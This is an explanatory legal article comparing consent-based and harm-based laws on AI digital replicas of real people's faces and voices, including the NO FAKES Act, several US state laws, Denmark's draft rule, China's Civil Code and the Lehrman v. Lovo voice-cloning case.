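# Consent-based and harm-based rules for synthetic likenesses of real people

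## Digital replicas and the two kinds of rule

A digital replica is a new, computer-generated, highly realistic image, video or voice that people can readily identify as a particular real person. Generative AI models, which can produce one from a written request or a short sample, have made such replicas cheap and convincing. A singer can now hear her own voice on a song she never recorded. Lawmakers have responded with two kinds of rule, which often lead to opposite results on the same facts. Some laws forbid a replica unless the person whose face, body or voice it imitates (the depicted person) agreed to it. Others forbid it only when it causes or threatens a harm that the law defines, such as fraud, sexual humiliation or the deception of voters.

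### What counts as a digital replica

The definition above follows the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a U.S. Senate bill that would give everyone in the United States a right to authorise replicas of themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

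The bill defines a replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" in which the voice or visual likeness of a particular person, living or dead, is "readily identifiable". The representation qualifies only if the person never performed or appeared in the material, or if they did but someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance.

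A replica has to be computer-generated, so the definition excludes human look-alikes and sound-alikes. Other law may still apply to look-alikes. New York courts have allowed claims over look-alike models, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, a guide to that state's law. A replica also has to be highly realistic, which excludes cartoons and would exclude the robot in a wig, gown and jewellery that Samsung once used to evoke the game-show host Vanna White. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law. The definition applies to voice and picture separately. The comic actor Bert Lahr once sued over a commercial in which an imitation of his voice accompanied a cartoon duck. If an advertiser made that commercial today with a voice clone, only the voice would be a digital replica.

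Edited recordings are harder to classify. Trimming a speech or cleaning up its sound does not change its character, while an edit that makes the speaker appear to endorse the opposite view plainly does. The bill gives no test for edits in between, such as removing every hesitation. It does exclude remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder, which is often a record company rather than the singer.

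A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but is not recognisable as any real one. It depicts no real person, so nobody can be asked for permission. New York instead requires advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers from 9 June 2026, as Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI Generated Performers in Advertising* reports. Performers' unions bargain over such characters separately. An invented face can still match a stranger's. The committee's version of S. 4591 removes liability for a purely coincidental resemblance if the stranger has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value.

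The committee also changed the original bill's term "unauthorized digital replica", and the amended bill mostly refers to the unauthorised use of a replica. "Replica" describes a kind of object, including one that an actor has approved and been paid for, and whether anyone has done wrong with it depends on the rule.

### Two triggers and five questions

Under a consent-based rule, a use is unlawful if the depicted person did not authorise it, whether or not anyone shows harm. Under a harm-based rule, a use is unlawful only if it causes a defined harm, is intended to cause that harm, or belongs to a class that the law presumes harmful. A person may therefore suffer badly from a replica and still have no claim if the law does not list that kind of harm.

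The two rules also differ in when a user can know whether a replica is allowed. A user can check for permission before publication, but harm may depend on how an audience reacts, which nobody knows until afterwards.

Besides what triggers liability, a rule also specifies which act it covers (making a replica, publishing it, or selling a tool that produces replicas), what exceptions it makes, who is liable, and what the remedy is.

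New York's privacy statute is a good first example because its main provision, reproduced in Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law*, is one sentence long and has not changed since 1903. It makes it a misdemeanour for any person, firm or corporation to use a living person's name, portrait or picture "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. A companion section adds injunctions and damages. The statute contains few exceptions, among them a photographer's display of work at the photographer's own place of business, but Right of Publicity Roadmap describes a large body of court decisions that protect newsworthy uses and matters of public interest.

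On the second question alone, this is a pure consent rule. The answers to the first and third limit it largely to commerce, so a newspaper may print a portrait that a soap company would need consent to use.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases show where the two kinds of rule give different results. In these cases, the pure consent rule requires consent for every act, from making a replica to selling it, with no exceptions. The pure harm rule depends only on whether someone has suffered, or is likely to suffer, deception, financial loss, sexual humiliation or damage to reputation.

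In the first case, a producer clones a well-known singer's voice for a new song and releases it with a clear label stating that the vocal is AI-generated. The consent rule forbids this even with the label. Under the harm rule, the label matters a great deal because it removes most of the deception. To win, the singer would have to prove that she lost money, perhaps because a client used the clone instead of hiring her.

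In the second case, a man generates a sexual image of a woman he knows, a private person, and never shows it to anyone. The consent rule makes him liable as soon as he creates it. The harm rule probably does not, because she does not know about the image and nobody else has seen it. A legislature could change that result by presuming that making such an image is harmful in itself, or by counting the risk that it leaks. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, targets a later step than creation. According to *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release issued before the bill passed, it would "criminalize the publication" of such images.

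The third case is a satirical video that uses a replica of a mayor's face and voice to show her thanking the city's potholes for their years of service. A pure consent rule would let the mayor block the video. The harm rule permits it as long as viewers understand that it is satire. If somebody else later passes off a ten-second clip as a real speech, that person is responsible for the deception, not the satirist.

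In the last case, a film studio recreates a dead actor for a film about the actor's life. The consent rule is difficult to apply because the actor can no longer give or refuse consent. It must either let someone else decide, usually the heirs, or forbid the film permanently. If the heirs hold the right and the studio never asked them, the film is unlawful. The harm rule has limited application because the dead cannot feel humiliation and American defamation law gives them no claim. Under this rule, the film is lawful unless it misleads audiences about what they are watching or costs the heirs income.

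The consent rule therefore forbids all four if nobody has given permission, while the harm rule probably allows all four on these facts alone. Both results are uncomfortable, which helps to explain why legislatures seldom adopt either rule in its pure form.

### Where the two rules come from

The consent side begins with privacy. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* for a "right to be let alone". Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that they were concerned more with emotional well-being than with economic loss. Twelve years later, New York's highest court considered the idea in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*. A flour company had circulated about 25,000 copies of Abigail Roberson's portrait under the words "Flour of the Family" without asking her. Roberson alleged that the jeers of people who recognised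 her had made her ill, and she sought $15,000. She did not claim libel, and the portrait was by all accounts a good one. Chief Judge Parker (1902) rejected her claim because he feared that a right of privacy would extend to any unwelcome comment on a person's looks or habits. But he added that the legislature could forbid advertisers to use a person's picture without consent. Public anger at the decision pushed the legislature to do so in 1903. Lakshmi Gandhi, writing for History.com, describes the result as the country's first state privacy law.

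Privacy law of this kind protected people's feelings, an interest that is hard to sell. This became a problem when two chewing-gum companies fought over photographs of baseball players. Haelan Laboratories had contracts for the exclusive use of certain players' pictures. Its rival Topps argued that the contracts were only promises by the players not to sue, so Haelan could not enforce them against anyone else. Judge Frank (1953), writing for a federal appeals court in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, disagreed. He observed that actors and ballplayers usually object to going unpaid rather than to being seen. He therefore recognised a separate "right of publicity", which its owner could grant exclusively to one buyer. The phrase now refers to the right, mostly in US state law, to control certain uses of one's name, image or voice. A licence is permission to use a likeness,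 limited by purpose, time or medium. *Haelan* is no longer good law in New York. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the state's highest court held in 1984 that the right exists there only by statute.

*Midler v. Ford* extended legal protection to voices, and its facts come close to the first test case. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a Ford commercial. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

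Most of Midler's possible claims failed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) found that California's publicity statute did not help her, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. He also rejected unfair competition, the theory on which Bert Lahr had won the right to proceed. That theory depended on harm to Midler's market, but short car commercials would not have saturated her audience, and she did not make commercials. She won the appeal on the ground that the defendants had taken part of her identity for their own profit. The holding covers only deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The case ended in a $400,000 award, according to the University of Oregon page. A voice clone can now replace an imitator such as Hedwig, but a song that is labelled as a clone and advertises nothing would still fall outside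 the holding.

Harm-based rules are older and come from the law of defamation and fraud. Parker wrote that, for a picture to be libellous under the New York law of his day, its publication had to expose the person to "contempt, ridicule, or obloquy". He thought that a woman's portrait in an advertisement for certain medicines might well do so, but that one in a flour advertisement did not. The mayor in the third test case might have had an argument under that wording, since the purpose of satire is ridicule, but modern constitutional law on public figures has made such claims far harder to win. Fraud requires a falsehood that someone relies on and is harmed by. Federal trademark law has a related commercial rule, which imposes liability for deceiving people about a person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with another, or about their approval of goods, as quoted in WIPO's *In the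 Courts* (2007). Permission matters under these rules mainly as evidence, for example that a celebrity really gave an endorsement and so it deceived nobody.

Most laws mix the two tests, and the five questions show where. S. 4591, for example, is consent-based but includes a test of deception. It applies to unauthorised replicas, with an exception for documentary and biographical works, but a studio loses that exception if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part.

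New York's law on dead performers has moved from a harm-based rule towards a consent-based one. The 2020 version made a digital replica unlawful only if the use was "likely to deceive the public" into thinking the performance authentic. Later amendments removed that condition, a change that benefits estates at the expense of creative uses, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap. The most recent amendment, which took effect on 11 December 2025, requires the prior consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness and separately prohibits unauthorised replicas of dead performers, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) adds that it also widens the definition of a digital replica. Under the 2020 wording, a studio that plainly told audiences it had recreated a dead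 actor could have used that disclosure as a defence, but now it needs the heirs' permission or one of the statute's exceptions for expressive works.

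## What consent-based laws forbid

For living people, New York's consent rule still mostly covers advertising and trade. S. 4591, the NO FAKES Act, would go further by giving every individual a federal right to decide who may publish a replica of their face or voice, whether in a song, a film or a commercial. Several states already have narrower versions of that right. Denmark's draft law and China's Civil Code reach a similar result on a different basis, by protecting a likeness as part of the person.

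### The right in S. 4591

The version of the bill that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate on 24 June 2026 gives "each individual or right holder" the right to authorise the use of a digital replica. The individual does not have to be famous or have earned money from their face. Senator Chris Coons, who leads the bill with Senator Marsha Blackburn, said that it should protect people "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington", according to a press release from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

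The bill calls this a property right, but a living person cannot sell it. She can only license it, for up to ten years at a time. The committee also ruled out involuntary transfers, including those that result from bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. If a singer goes bankrupt, for example, her creditors cannot take the right to approve clones of her voice.

An exclusive licence can still give a company much of what it would get from a sale. The bill's definition of a right holder includes anyone who acquires the right to authorise replicas "through a license, inheritance, or otherwise". A record label with such a licence could approve replicas that the singer dislikes, as long as they fall within the uses the licence describes. A label that has only an exclusive recording contract with her could also sue people who publish unauthorised clones. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the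 Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the bill's limits on these deals are too weak to protect performers. The concern is reasonable, because the ban on sale prevents a permanent loss of control, but a performer with little bargaining power could still lose control for a decade.

The right covers the public display, distribution, transmission or communication of a replica, and any other way of making it available to the public. It does not cover making one. The man in the second test case, who generates a sexual image of a woman he knows and shows it to nobody, would therefore not be liable under S. 4591, even though the bill is consent-based and he never asked her. The result is less clear if he sends the image to one friend. "Distribution" and "transmission" could describe that message, but the list ends with "otherwise making available to the public", which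 suggests that every listed act must reach the public. Limiting the right to publication has a practical advantage, because a ban on making replicas would apply to files that never leave someone's computer, and nobody could enforce it without searching private devices.

An ordinary user who publishes an unauthorised replica is liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is a replica and that the right holder did not authorise its use. Someone who forwards a cloned speech believing it is real has not broken the rule. A small business that relied on an agency's convincing but false assurance that an actor had agreed probably hasn't either. The bill also exempts news, biography, satire and fleeting uses, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

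Under the bill, publishers cannot defend themselves by showing that a disclaimer told the audience the replica was unauthorised or AI-generated. In the first test case, the singer whose cloned voice appears on a clearly labelled song would win without showing that anyone was deceived or that she lost bookings, unless one of the exceptions applied. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) explains that French criminal law punishes people who disseminate AI-generated images or words of a person without consent if the artificial origin is neither obvious nor expressly mentioned. A label on the same song would therefore take it outside the French offence. The laws differ on labels because they protect different interests, and a label can prevent deception but does not give the singer payment or control over the use of her voice.

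A label could still help a biographical film under S. 4591, which exempts such a film only if it does not mislead viewers about whether the person took part. A studio could cite an opening caption as evidence that viewers were not misled, but the caption would not be a defence in itself.

### Up to seventy years after death

The right lasts for ten years after death, whether or not the person ever made money from it. Heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. For each renewal, they must show "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the previous two years and file a sworn notice with the Register of Copyrights.

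Suppose an actor dies on 1 March 2030. Her heirs hold the right until 1 March 2040 without doing anything. To keep it until 2045, they need both a qualifying public use and a notice between March 2038 and March 2040. Twelve consecutive renewals would extend the right to the limit in 2100, but it ends if they miss one.

The committee made renewal much easier for performers' estates. Its version counts a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable as active use while it is commercially available. As long as one of the actor's films remains on sale, her heirs need only file the paperwork. The schoolteacher's family will usually have no such use to show, and their right will end after ten years. A family that wants a dead relative left alone is therefore in a weaker position than one that keeps selling his image. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's promise to protect everyone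 equally, though it makes sense if the purpose of the right after death is to protect an estate's business.

The right would also apply to people who died before the bill became law. If the person died at least ten years earlier, the heirs would have to register within 90 days of the act taking effect and show public use in the two years before enactment. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so his estate could hold the federal right until August 2047. James Dean died in September 1955, which puts him past the seventy-year limit. Under this bill, a studio could put a replica of Dean in a new film without permission, although it would still have to check state law.

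### From the 2023 draft to the Senate floor

The sponsors released the measure as a discussion draft in 2023, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later Senate hearing notes. They introduced it as a bill on 31 July 2024. On the same day, the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*, which concluded that existing law left serious gaps and urged Congress to create a federal right.

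Much of the Office's advice matches S. 4591. It recommended protecting everyone, not only celebrities, and covering both commercial and non-commercial uses. It would have made people liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica but not for creating one. It also wanted people to be able to license the right for a limited number of years but never assign it. The Office was cautious about protection after death, advising that any such term be limited, perhaps with an extension for estates that continue to exploit the person's identity.

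The bill departs from that advice in two ways. The Office preferred to protect free speech through a balancing test, in which a court weighs the circumstances of each use, while S. 4591 lists exceptions. A list is easier for a publisher to apply in advance, but it may miss a worthwhile use that nobody thought of. The Office also recommended that Congress let states give people more protection than the federal law does, which S. 4591 would partly prevent.

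The 2024 bill did not pass, and neither did a version its sponsors introduced in April 2025. They reintroduced it on 20 May 2026 as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts this as the measure's fourth appearance in roughly three years. The main additions were a procedure for users to contest removals and an exclusion for libraries, archives and educational institutions.

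By then, companies that the bill would regulate supported it. OpenAI and IBM had endorsed the 2024 version, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals' Voices and Likenesses*, from Senator Blackburn's office. In June 2026, her office's list of endorsers also included YouTube, TikTok, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the three largest music companies. The EFF remained opposed. Trendacosta (2026) argued on its behalf in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas.

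The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Complete Music Update reports that three Republican members raised free speech concerns at the same meeting. One of them, Ted Cruz, voted for the bill but then blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September over its effect on speech. Blackburn had asked for unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. An attempt to add the bill to a wider package on AI and children's online safety had already failed, according to Raw Story.

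Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut, but senators can still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, which takes far more floor time. If both chambers have not passed it by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### State laws already in force

Tennessee was the first state to rewrite its likeness law with AI voice clones in mind. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, amended a 1984 statute and took effect on 1 July 2024. The amended law gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Anyone who makes an individual's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the individual did not authorise the use, is liable even if the material is not an advertisement.

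The act's definition of a voice includes simulations, whether or not a computer produced them. It could therefore cover Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler, which S. 4591 would exclude because a human sang it. Tennessee also allows a living person to transfer the right outright. After death the right lasts ten years and then continues for as long as someone uses it commercially, so Presley's estate could in principle keep it for centuries.

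California's AB 1836, which took effect on 1 January 2025, protects only the dead. The state already required consent to use a dead celebrity's likeness in advertising and on products, but it exempted films, songs and other expressive works. AB 1836 ended that exemption for digital replicas. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a replica of a dead person in an audiovisual work or sound recording now needs consent from whoever holds the rights. The law applies for seventy years after death, and only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, so a schoolteacher's family would probably have no claim.

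The word "produces" makes AB 1836 stricter than S. 4591 in one respect, because a studio can become liable before it releases anything. But the studio in the fourth test case, which recreates a dead actor for a film about the actor's life, might not need consent. AB 1836 and S. 4591 both have an exception for biographical works that portray the person as himself without misleading viewers about his participation. If the studio cast the dead actor as a detective in a new thriller, neither exception would apply.

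An amendment to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act took effect on the same day as AB 1836. It forbids knowingly distributing a sound recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorised digital replica. It covers people during their lives and for fifty years after death. Like Tennessee's act, it builds on a right that the holder can transfer.

New York's law on dead performers, which lasts for forty years after death, now applies to replicas in films and recordings. Living people have only the 1903 statute, and courts have generally read "trade" in that statute to exclude expressive works. A New York singer's heirs may therefore be able to stop a new song in her cloned voice, even though she could not have stopped one while she was alive.

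### What the federal bill would do to state law

The federal bill S. 4591 would preempt, or override, any state claim that protects a person's voice or visual likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work". The bill does not define that phrase, but it presumably covers films, songs and games, not ordinary advertisements. States could therefore still pass new laws about replicas in advertising.

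The bill also leaves some state law in place. It preserves claims that state law already recognized on 2 January 2025, both those regarding digital replicas and those against people who supply tools capable of making them. It also preserves statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date. The summary from Senator Blackburn's office, "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas", is therefore broader than the text.

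The cut-off date falls one day after AB 1836 and the Illinois amendment took effect, so both survive, as does the ELVIS Act. New York's latest amendment may not survive, because it took effect in December 2025. The state already had a law on replicas of dead performers in January 2025, so a court would have to decide whether the amendment created a new claim or revised an old one. If the claim is new, New York heirs would lose what the amendment added for films and recordings and would have to rely on the federal right.

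It is also unclear whether the federal bill would preserve older court-made law. The claim recognised in *Midler* plainly existed on the cut-off date, but the case had nothing to do with computers. If "regarding a digital replica" means any claim that could apply to one, the *Midler* claim survives. If it means only law written with replicas in mind, the bill would displace that claim for voice clones in films and songs.

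This preemption would protect a film distributor only from new state rules of the same kind. The distributor would still have to comply with the federal act and with Tennessee, California and Illinois law. A state could not, for example, decide in 2027 to forbid making replicas for films, as California did for replicas of dead people.

### Denmark's draft and the argument over copyright

Denmark has proposed adding two rules to its Copyright Act. Section 73a would forbid publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as their appearance or voice, without their consent. It would protect everyone during their lives and for fifty years after death, with an exception for satire and social criticism that has limits on harmful misinformation. The other rule would protect performers and artists against realistic digital reproductions of their performances.

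Denmark notified the European Commission of the draft, as EU members must do with certain technical rules, and the Commission sent comments on 3 February 2026. The Commission's IP Helpdesk still described the draft as a proposal on 1 June, before its planned start on 1 July.

The choice of copyright law is controversial because copyright normally protects things that people create. A photographer has copyright in a portrait because she made it, and it would be odd to protect the sitter's face as though he had made that. People also routinely sell copyrights, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect identity and privacy. The European Parliament's research service has called the Danish approach novel because it would protect personality through copyright law, and the IP Helpdesk notes that Europeans still disagree about the right legal framework and whether new rights are necessary.

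The performers' rule is easier to defend on this point, because copyright statutes have long included rights for performers. The best argument for putting section 73a in copyright law is practical. Platforms already have staff and software for copyright complaints, and a clear statutory ban would let people report a replica as illegal content without first proving damage to their reputation. But the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets the rules for such reports, covers all illegal content, so people could also have reported replicas if Denmark had put the ban in a privacy statute.

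A statute's name probably matters less than its terms. A ban on publishing someone's face without their consent can protect that person whichever act contains it. The right to refuse consent would become a different sort of right if the law let the person sell it.

### Likeness in China's Civil Code

China's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, covers likeness in its book on personality rights, alongside reputation and privacy. Article 1018 gives every natural person a right to make, use and publish their own likeness and to permit others to use it. It defines a likeness as an external image, in any medium, by which people can identify a particular person. The definition does not require realism, so a recognisable drawing or sculpture counts.

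Article 1019 combines the two kinds of rule. It forbids infringing the right by vilifying or defacing someone's image, or by forging it with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Because the second ban covers making a likeness, the man in the second test case would be liable in China as soon as he generated the image. The article also forbids a photographer or other copyright owner to publish a portrait without the sitter's consent.

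Article 1020 allows people to use an already public likeness where necessary for personal study, art appreciation, teaching or research. It also exempts unavoidable uses in news reporting, uses by state bodies carrying out their duties, images of public places, and uses that protect the public interest or the depicted person's own rights. Satire is not on the list, so the makers of the video about the mayor and her potholes would have to argue that it served the public interest.

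Article 1023 extends these rules to voices, and the Beijing Internet Court applied it to a voice clone in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company supplied them to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. Yin later found her voice in works she had never recorded. The court held that the right in a person's voice extends to an AI-generated voice that people can recognise as that person's. The media company could license its recordings, but that did not include permission to clone Yin's voice. Yin won an apology and 250,000 yuan in damages.

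### Property or part of the person

The difference between property and personality rights is clearest when someone wants to sell. Suppose a manager offers to buy all rights in a 20-year-old singer's voice, and she needs the money. In Tennessee, she can sell them outright, and the manager can license clones over her objections thirty years later. Under S. 4591, she can give the manager exclusive control for at most ten years. Under Article 992 of China's Civil Code, she cannot give up or transfer a personality right, although she can license the use of her voice.

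A right that people can sell benefits some of them. *Haelan* showed that a buyer pays for exclusivity only if the law lets the buyer enforce it against rivals. The buyer may also have lawyers when the performer has none. A session singer who discovers her clone on a streaming service might be glad to have a label sue on her behalf. The drawback is that the owner's consent is enough to make a replica lawful even if the performer objects.

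The two approaches also differ after death. Where likeness is property, heirs can sell it to strangers and governments can tax it. In 2021 the U.S. Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's image and likeness at about $4.15 million at his death, while the tax authority had argued for $161 million. An estate with a large tax bill has a reason to license replicas that the dead person might have hated. In China the right does not pass to heirs, and no company can buy it. Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over an infringement of their likeness, or other close relatives if none of these is alive. Protection therefore ends when no close relatives are left.

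Property law and personality law also tend to offer different remedies. A property owner usually wants the profits or the market price of a licence, which may be close to nothing for a person whose likeness has never been used commercially. Personality law can offer an apology and compensation for distress, which are worth as much to an unknown person as to a star. But a legislature can correct this weakness of property law. S. 4591 provides fixed sums, starting at $5,000 per work, so the eighth grader in Wilmington would not have to prove that her likeness had market value.

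S. 4591 combines the two approaches. Its ban on sale during a person's life treats the voice as part of the person, while its rules for heirs treat the voice as an asset. The word "property" is also tactically useful in the United States, because federal law protects websites from many claims over what users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The table applies the five questions to each law.

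| Law | Act covered | What triggers liability | Main exceptions | Who is liable | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4591 (bill) | Making a replica available to the public; supplying tools aimed at particular people | No authorisation, plus knowledge or notice | News, biography, satire, fleeting use; none for sexually explicit replicas | Publishers, some tool suppliers, hosts after notice | Fixed sums or actual loss and profits; injunction |
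| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Making a voice or likeness available; commercial use; supplying tools made for the purpose | No authorisation, plus knowledge | News, biography, satire, fleeting use | Publishers, advertisers, some tool suppliers | Damages, profits, injunction; also a misdemeanour |
| California, AB 1836 | Producing or distributing a replica of a dead person in a film or recording | No consent from the rights holder | News, biography, satire, fleeting use | Producers and distributors | $10,000 or actual loss, whichever is greater |
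| New York, living people | Use in advertising or trade | No written consent | Newsworthy and expressive uses, mostly through court decisions | Advertisers and traders | Damages, injunction; also a misdemeanour |
| New York, the dead | Commercial use of a likeness; replicas of dead performers | No consent from heirs or executors | Certain expressive works | Whoever uses the likeness or replica | Damages |
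| Illinois | Distributing a recording or film that contains a replica; commercial use of identity | No consent; for replicas, also knowledge | News and certain expressive works | Distributors and commercial users | Damages, injunction |
| Denmark, section 73a (draft) | Publishing a realistic digital imitation | No consent | Satire and social criticism, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Whoever publishes it | Removal after a report to the platform |
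| China, Civil Code | Making, using or publishing a likeness | No consent; separately, vilifying or forging an image | Study, news, official duties, public interest | Whoever makes, uses or publishes it | Order to stop, apology, damages |

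## What counts as valid consent: licences and performers' union contracts

Consent-based laws require permission, but a permission can be so broad that it protects nobody. Before 2023, the fine print in some film contracts let the producer use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice", according to *FAQs on AI*, which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA published for its members. If signing such a contract counts as consent, the actor has agreed to every replica the producer might make of her. How well a consent rule protects people therefore depends largely on who has to agree, to which use, for how long and in what form, and on whether the person can later change her mind.

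### Licence terms in the NO FAKES Act

S. 4591, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would limit a living person's licence to ten years and recognise it only if it is in writing, is signed by the person or an authorised representative, and includes "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Permission to clone a narrator's voice for three named audiobooks would be specific enough, while permission to use it "in all media, for any purpose" almost certainly would not. The bill does not define "reasonably specific", so courts would have to decide cases in between, such as "promotion of the album and related products".

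Children would get more protection. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval and could last for five years or until their 18th birthday, whichever was shorter. If a 15-year-old singer licensed her voice, the licence would expire within three years and she could decide again as an adult.

The bill gives people no right to end a valid licence early, so a person who regretted one would have to wait for it to expire unless the contract allowed her to withdraw. After expiry, a studio could keep showing a film it had made under the licence, but it could not make a new replica of her. That is fair to a studio that spent millions relying on her consent. Chinese law makes it easier to withdraw. Article 1022 of the Civil Code lets the person depicted end a fixed-term likeness licence early for good reason, after reasonable notice, although she may have to compensate the other side.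 Article 1021 requires courts to read disputed terms in her favour.

None of the bill's requirements would apply to a licence under a collective bargaining agreement "that addresses digital replicas", so for many working performers the union contract would in effect set the rules on consent. The exemption makes sense where a union has negotiated better terms than a statute could set for a whole industry. But it contains no minimum standard, so an agreement with weak protections would also qualify. It would also remove the federal requirement of court approval for children.

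### Vague clauses in California and New York

California and New York already have rules about how specific a replica clause must be. California's AB 2602 covers contracts for personal or professional services and has applied to new performances since 1 January 2025. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if the clause allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers replicas. The lawyer's involvement counts only if the commercial terms appear clearly in a document that the person signed or initialled. New York's General Obligations Law has almost the same test.

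A clause is unenforceable only if all three conditions are met, so some vague clauses survive. Suppose a model with no lawyer and no union signs a contract that lets a clothing company use her digital likeness "for any purpose". The company cannot rely on that clause to replace her at the next shoot. If her lawyer had negotiated the same words, with clear commercial terms, the company probably could. S. 4591 would require a description even if she had a lawyer. The state rules mainly protect people who do not understand what they are signing, while the federal bill would also limit what a well-advised person can sign away.

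The state rules also only cancel the clause, leaving the rest of the contract in place, and do not award damages. To recover money for a replica the company had already used, the model would need another claim, such as one under New York's privacy statute.

### Two voices bought for research

A precise permission does little to protect a performer if the buyer ignores it. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. According to their complaint, an anonymous buyer told Lehrman in May 2020 that the recordings were for internal, academic research. When Lehrman asked, the buyer guaranteed not to use them for anything else, and paid him $1,200. A few months earlier, Sage had earned $400 from another buyer, who said the recordings were "test scripts for radio ads" that nobody outside the company would hear.

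Both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated voice-overs by subscription. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned". In court it relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever and for any purpose except commercials and broadcast spots.

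In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether it describes a valid claim.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The chat messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York privacy statute | Goes ahead | "Voice" includes a digital clone of a living person's voice |
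| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it plausibly did not have |
| Copyright: Sage's original recording in Lovo's marketing | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly played part of the actual recording |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
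| Copyright: helping customers to infringe | Dismissed | No sign that customers copied the original recordings |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices did not work as trademarks |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo sold the voices as clones, and this law does not cover false claims about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
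| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The privacy statute displaces them |

The contract ruling deals most directly with buyers who go beyond the consent they were given. Oetken found it plausible that the chat messages narrowed Fiverr's standard terms, so Lovo could not assume that a general licence covered uses it had promised to avoid. He thought the messages could bind the company even though the buyers had written under screen names and signed nothing else. A freelancer can therefore limit her consent in an ordinary online chat, as long as she keeps the messages.

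The privacy claim did not depend on any promise. Lovo argued that because New York had passed a separate law on replicas of dead performers, the older privacy statute must exclude replicas of the living. The judge disagreed. New York's courts had already held that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a "portrait", and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also declined to dismiss the claim under the statute's one-year time limit, because a voice generator keeps producing new clips and each may count as a new publication. This matters for performers because they may discover a clone late, as Sage did more than three years after selling the recordings.

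The consumer protection ruling points to a legal risk for anyone who buys a voice from an intermediary. Lovo offered its paying subscribers "full commercial rights", but it did not have the actor's permission to pass on. A subscriber who used one of these clones in an advertisement could be liable to the actor under the same privacy statute, because the actor had never given written consent to that use.

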